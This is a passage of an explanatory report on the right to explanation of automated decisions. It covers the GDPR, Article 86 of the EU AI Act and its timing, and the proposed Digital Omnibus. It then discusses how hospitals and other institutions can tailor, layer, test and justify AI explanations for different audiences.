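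Neither answer justifies the lender's rule. The applicant still doesn't know why the formula treats one missed payment as equivalent to €8,000 of income, or why the threshold is 10. If the lender instead took off four points for each of her two children, it could tell her just as truthfully that it would have approved her if she had only one child. The judgment doesn't clearly entitle her to a justification, since the "principles" it refers to are the ones the company follows when it uses her data, whether or not they are good.

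### When a person makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a manager reads a system's ranking of job applicants and then makes the decision himself, a rejected applicant probably can't use the GDPR to demand an explanation of the ranking unless the manager drew strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses such cases.

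| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| How the decision comes about | By automated processing alone, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | On the basis of a system's output, even if a person decides |
| Systems covered | Any that process personal data | High-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
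| Who has to explain | The controller, which determines how and why to use the data | The deployer, which uses the system |
| What they have to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III includes systems for hiring, education and assessing creditworthiness. *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken", which may also cover the human part of a decision. An employer might have to tell the applicant what influenced the manager, as well as what the system contributed.

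Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. It would therefore add little for CK, who already has a right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet. At most, she might use it to ask the phone company what part the score played in its decision.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but shortly before that date the EU adopted an amending law called the AI Omnibus. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that this law postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of the companies that supply and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so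 this postponement does not cover it. The forum's separate chart, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, shows that the general starting date of August 2, 2026 did not change.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. But it gives people rights only against those who use high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then no Annex III system is legally high-risk, so nobody can yet use the right. The classification rules also exempt some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems are exempt.

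A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which anyone can read, and that the legislature postponed specific parts of the Act but not this article. The reasons for the delay also don't fit Article 86 well. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the postponement to late technical standards and a need for more guidance, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it rejected her.

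The company's argument seems slightly stronger on the wording and the applicant's on the purpose, and the question is unsettled. Even if she is right, she may not know there is anything to ask about. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them is in the postponed part of the Act. The GDPR is more helpful because it requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions without being asked.

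### Proposed changes to Article 22

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission presented it in November 2025 in the same package as the AI Omnibus, but it is not yet law. Lawyers generally read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. According to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper by the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. For example, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision.

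The proposal has met resistance. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. There were five compromise texts between January and June alone, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), so the early one is not a reliable guide to the governments' final position. In Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

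The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations can't begin until Parliament has adopted its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. For now, Article 22 reads as it did when the CJEU decided CK's case.

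Any change to Article 22 could also affect the right to an explanation, because Article 15 relies on it to define the decisions that companies have to explain. If the final law narrowed that definition, fewer people could demand an explanation. If it kept the definition and only widened the exceptions, companies could automate more decisions but would have to give more people an explanation.

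## Fitting explanations to different audiences

The Court of Justice ruled that a formula alone would not explain CK's credit score to her. An engineer looking for a fault in the same score would want that formula, so an institution may need several explanations of one system.

### One tool and five audiences

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that recommends treatments for prostate cancer. For a 71-year-old man, it recommends regular monitoring instead of surgery, and his doctor makes the final decision. At least five groups of people need to know something about the tool. The times below are rough guesses.

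| Audience | Question | Suitable form | Level of detail | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What makes the tool go wrong, and how can we fix it? | Logs, tests that change one input at a time, tools for examining the model's internals | Everything, down to code and training data | Days or weeks |
| Clinician | Should I follow this recommendation for this patient? | One screen beside the patient's record | The main factors, how sure the tool is, and which patients it judges badly | A minute or two |
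| Patient | What does this mean for me, and what else could I do? | A conversation and a page to take home | The options, the likely results of each, and how far the tool influenced the doctor | Ten minutes with the doctor, then some days at home |
| Hospital's auditor | Does the tool do what the hospital claims, for every group of patients? | Records of recommendations, overrides and results | Thousands of cases, broken down by group | Weeks or months |
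| Public | Should the hospital use this tool, and who answers for it? | A short published report | Purpose, overall results, known failures, the person in charge | A few minutes |

An explanation designed for one audience can fail another. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a spot on a lung scan an 87% chance of being malignant and shows a heat map of the areas that most influenced the estimate. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, neither the number nor the map answers the question. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the tool recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A hospital can check whether patients understood by asking them about these four points after the appointment.

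Huang and Grote point out that when a human has the final say, the person affected also has to understand how that human used the recommendation. The man with prostate cancer needs to know this if he wants to contest the decision.

People who design medical tools have come to similar conclusions. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which assessed a tool that predicts diabetes partly from patients' genes, favors keeping support for the clinician's judgment separate from what patients read. Developers interviewed for *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) wanted short summaries for patients and for clinicians in a hurry, and fuller information for complex cases. The same doctor may therefore need different explanations depending on the case and the time available.

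Patients also disagree about what they want. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man saw no reason to ask his doctor which tools he used, just as he wouldn't ask a plumber. Another wanted to be told if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about the AI before the appointment, so they had time to think. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians in another set of focus groups feared that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients. A hospital could satisfy most of these people by mentioning the tool in one sentence before the appointment and telling patients how to find out more.

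### Choosing the means to suit the end

The principle behind the table is called the means-end account of explainable AI. On this account, the end of an explanation is set by what it should explain, to whom, and why, and the means is how it explains it. An institution ought to use a particular kind of explanation if, and only if, it serves the end. A hospital that shows patients bar charts because its software happens to draw them has chosen the means without first considering what patients need explained and why.

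The right explanation depends on the person's purpose as well as who they are, because one person can have several purposes. Suppose the hospital tells the man that the tool would have recommended surgery if he had weighed ten kilos less. This may help him spot a mistake in his recorded weight. But it may mislead him if he wants to become fit for surgery, because it correctly describes how the tool behaves without explaining what makes surgery dangerous. If the tool treats weight as a sign of general health, for example, a crash diet would change the recommendation without making the operation any safer.

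On this account, an institution should match the explanation to the goal, but the account doesn't specify which goals are worth having. A hospital that only wanted fewer complaints could follow it by giving patients whatever explanation calmed them down. The goals have to come from elsewhere, such as the claims about planning, contestation and respect in the debates over a right to explanation.

### The ICO's six types of explanation

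The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has produced the best-known practical list of things to explain. *What goes into an explanation?*, part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, describes six types of explanation. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025 and may change. It leaves institutions to match the types to audiences, and the last column below shows one way to do this for the cancer tool.

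| Type | What it tells people | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the decision came out as it did | The tumour is small and slow-growing | Clinician, patient |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | How to reach the team that reviews disputed recommendations | Patient, public |
| Data | What data went into the model and into this decision | The man's March scan, and the past patients whose records trained the tool | Developer, auditor, patient |
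| Fairness | What the institution did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person like similar people | Surgery rates for men of different ethnic groups with similar tumours | Auditor, public |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is | The error rate for men over 70 | Developer, clinician, auditor |
| Impact | What the decision may do to the person, and the system to society | What happens if the tool wrongly recommends monitoring | Patient, public |

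The ICO divides each type in two. A process-based explanation shows that the institution built and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome-based one deals with a particular result. For fairness, the hospital might describe how it tested the tool on different groups (process) and tell the man whether similar patients got the same recommendation (outcome). It can give him most of the process-based material before his scan.

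Technical research has concentrated on explaining the rationale for a system's output, but people don't always ask for that. One patient in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of cardiac care, wanted reassurance that the technology was safe, worked and had been certified. A list of the factors behind his own result would not have given him that.

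### Accessibility as something that can fail a test

The six types are a list of subjects, and a hospital could cover them all in a document that nobody can read. To find out whether an explanation is accessible, it needs tests that the explanation could fail. For the page that the cancer patient takes home, they might be these:

- Plain language: after one reading, at least eight in ten patients can say what the tool recommended and why.
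- Length: patients can find the date of their next check-up within a minute.
- Format: a blind patient using a screen reader can answer the same questions, and no information depends on colour alone.
- Translation: patients who read the Polish version answer as well as those who read the English one.
- Timing: the page arrives early enough for a patient to ask a question and get a reply before he has to choose.
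- Further questions: a patient who rings the number on the page reaches someone who can answer within two working days.

The hospital can choose the exact figures, preferably before it sees the results. The ICO's *Task 6* says that UK institutions may have to make reasonable adjustments under the Equality Act 2010, and that people should be able to discuss a decision with a competent human.

Surveys suggest that many explanations would be too hard for a large share of adults to understand. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 31% of adults in the countries tested in 2023 scored at or below the second-lowest level in reading or arithmetic. The share ranged from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile. People at this level typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text or fill in a basic form.

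A survey by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, found that about 81% of 26,817 adults had "lower" health literacy (Jordan and Löbl, 2026, *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*). The share was at least 69% even among the most educated people in every age group. The OECD put only 26% of German adults in its low-skill group. Both figures can be right, because the OECD gave people tasks, while the German survey asked them how hard they found it to obtain, understand, judge and use health information. The German figure may reflect badly written information as much as weak readers, and Jordan and Löbl think services should change before individuals do.

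### Comprehension and satisfaction

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is easier than testing them, and researchers often only ask. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many such questionnaire items, including "Explanations are easily understandable". In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model to accompany technical charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These ratings don't measure whether people read the charts correctly or whether the system deserved the extra trust.

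Some recent studies have measured comprehension directly. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictional hospital discharge letter in Italian and had GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language. They asked 341 adults about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. The median score was 4 out of 5 for the simplified letter and 2 for the original. Among people with no background in health care, the medians were 3.5 and 1.

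A standard readability formula would have missed this improvement. It rated the new letter slightly harder to read than the old one (48.6 against 49.9, where higher means easier), presumably because such formulas measure the length of words and sentences and not whether the text is well organised or explains its terms. Satisfaction scores would have missed something too. Readers of the new letter felt much more able to follow the instructions without help, but they were not significantly better at identifying the date of the follow-up appointment. (Whether people got the old or new letter depended on whether their age was odd or even, which is close to random but not quite, and none of them was the patient.)

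A randomised trial, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit. It gave 803 people either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simpler version. Average scores on a comprehension quiz were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simpler report. More than 80% of participants had a university degree, so most had little to gain. Simplifying the report did not reduce anxiety, and people who understood it better tended to be slightly more anxious. This correlation counts against the common assumption that patients worry mainly because they can't follow the words, though it doesn't show that understanding caused the anxiety.

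Another approach is to measure what people can do. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 members of the public sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and AI explanations improved their performance. Sorting a report correctly is useful, but someone can do it without being able to say what the report means for the patient.

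### Whether simplifying distorts

Critics of simple explanations object that every simplification leaves something out, possibly something important. Suppose a hospital's AI tool makes the same recommendations as a panel of specialists 90% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for men over 70. If the hospital tells a 71-year-old man that the tool is "90% accurate", the statement is simple and true, but it will mislead him.

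The usual solution is to give explanations in layers. The ICO recommends putting the most relevant information first and the rest behind links or tabs, so that people don't have to read everything to find what they need. The man's page would then begin with the recommendation, the alternatives and the 70% figure, because that figure applies to him. The overall figure, the test methods and the list of factors could come later. The top layer can leave things out, but it shouldn't lead him to believe anything that a lower layer contradicts. The hospital can test this by questioning people who have read only the top layer and counting how many of their answers the full account contradicts.

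Whoever arranges the layers of an explanation has some power over what readers see. A hospital might put the tool's poor results for older men on a page that few people open and still truthfully say it had disclosed them.

Adding layers may also fail to correct a misunderstanding that began in the first one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people infer from charts explaining an AI system's decisions about credit card limits. One kind of chart shows how much each factor raised or lowered an applicant's score. It doesn't show what would happen if a factor changed, but people readily assume that it does. If a similar chart showed that the cancer patient's weight had counted against surgery, he might conclude, without support from the chart, that losing weight would change the recommendation.

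Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because readers need to know the hidden details to see what they can't infer from the explanation. In an experiment with 316 people, those who had seen only this kind of chart correctly answered 68% of the questions it could settle. For questions it couldn't settle, they chose the right answer, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 29% of the time. In earlier interviews with nine people, further charts, or a chatbot that fetched the right chart for each question, did not reliably correct their mistakes. They often kept their first interpretation and added the new information to it.

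### Explanations as conversations

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot to address the misreading. When someone asked a question that the chart couldn't answer, the chatbot explained why and then showed a chart that could. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. Those who had used the chatbot got 76% right, compared with 49% for those who had seen only the chart. With another kind of chart, the figures were 72% and 40%.

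People's ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly, so a satisfaction survey would have missed most of this gain. A second version of the chatbot pointed out the chart's limits without offering another chart. It also improved people's answers, but by less. Among people shown the first kind of chart, those told about its limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who weren't. An institution that designed its explanations to please people might therefore drop the warnings. Even with the full chatbot, people failed to recognise more than a third of the questions that the chart couldn't answer.

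A conversation also lets people ask about things the designers left out. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) studied an online tool for predicting the success of fertility treatment. People who tried it had questions about their own medical conditions and about factors the model didn't include. A fixed page can't cover all of these questions, but a chatbot could at least tell someone that the prediction doesn't account for her condition, which matters when she decides how much weight to give it.

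A language model may invent an answer. Xuan and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the model's role. The language model interprets the question and picks from a fixed set of methods, ordinary software runs the chosen method on the credit model, and the language model then describes the result in plain words. It also works from written notes on what each chart can and can't show. The figures are less likely to be invented this way, but the description can still be wrong.

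People may also trust a system more than they should because they can talk to it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat interface for explainable AI (XAI) with a dashboard of charts. The chat gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it, but both groups relied on the system too much, and a version of the chat run by language-model agents made this overreliance worse. The researchers suspect that both interfaces left people thinking they understood the system better than they did. The experiments on overseers' accuracy described earlier give similar reasons for caution.

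Another problem is that the institution explaining a decision may have an interest in how people respond. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that government agencies use AI to explain decisions and help people appeal, especially those who can't afford a lawyer. It warns that an agency might tamper with such a system to discourage appeals by giving people justifications invented after the decision, though it notes that officials can do the same in a letter. A chatbot could do this in thousands of private conversations, tailoring its wording to each person. One safeguard would be to let an auditor compare a sample of the conversations with records of the decisions.

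### Why the factors count

Suppose the man learns, from a page or a chatbot, that his age counted against surgery. The hospital might count age because older men recover less well and slow-growing tumours rarely kill them, or because it is short of beds. Like the mortgage applicant whose bank counted her loan history against her, he needs the justification for the rule to judge whether it is acceptable.

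Kolarova and Schmude propose four principles for designing justifications. Justifications should be normative, stating the values and purposes behind the system, and argumentative, giving points for and against. They should also be challengeable, or presented as open to disagreement, and relational, or suited to the relationship between the institution and the person it addresses.

Their examples concern a system for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's employment service planned to use until the plan was halted in 2020. One information sheet covers whether wrong ratings could harm people and gives arguments on both sides. Another lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development. Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in use, without which the list would be little more than a statement of good intentions.

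Justifications also help people choose what to challenge. If the man accepts that age should count but thinks the tool has misjudged his health, he can ask for a review of his own case. If he thinks age should count for less, he would do better to complain to the people who set the rule, because winning a review of his case won't change it. Kolarova and Schmude cite an experiment in which people helped decide which values should guide an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participation made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. It is less clear whether reading about values someone else chose would have the same effect.

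People may also accept a bad policy because the hospital has justified it persuasively, so someone with more power than the patient has to check it. Kolarova and Schmude argue that institutions should be mainly responsible for checking that decisions are legitimate and correct. They compare leaving this to individuals with cookie banners, which make people responsible for their privacy but give them no simple way to manage it, so many disengage and give up their rights.

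### When an adviser helps more than a simpler text

A clearer explanation won't help if the patient wants to know whether the tool is wrong about him. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations of a model can show at most that it makes errors somewhere. Suppose the patient is 71 and the tool recommends monitoring, but he learns that it would recommend surgery if he were 70 or 72. The tool is probably making a mistake, but the mistake could be in the recommendations for the other ages. To find out whether monitoring suits him, he needs medical evidence about his own case, which he could get from a second opinion.

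An adviser is also better for people who can't use written text, who have to meet deadlines and gather evidence for an appeal, or who have received frightening results. The simplified scan report left people as anxious as the original did. An adviser can notice that a reader is upset and tell her what will happen next, which the report couldn't do. A clear text is enough when many people need the same few facts, such as when to come back and whom to call.

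A patient who suspects a mistake may not get the best advice from the doctor who used the tool. Ankolekar notes that clinicians are short of time and often receive a score without the reasoning behind it. They may also have already deferred to the tool. In a study of mammogram reading that Ankolekar cites, incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their experience. The patient would do better to talk to a nurse or patient advocate who had no part in the decision and can call on a specialist.

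This need not take much staff time. If the tool makes 5,000 recommendations a year, a 15-minute conversation about each would take 1,250 hours, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. If only one patient in ten wanted a conversation, the total would be 125 hours. But the patients who most need an adviser may be the least likely to notice a printed offer, so staff should also make the offer in person.
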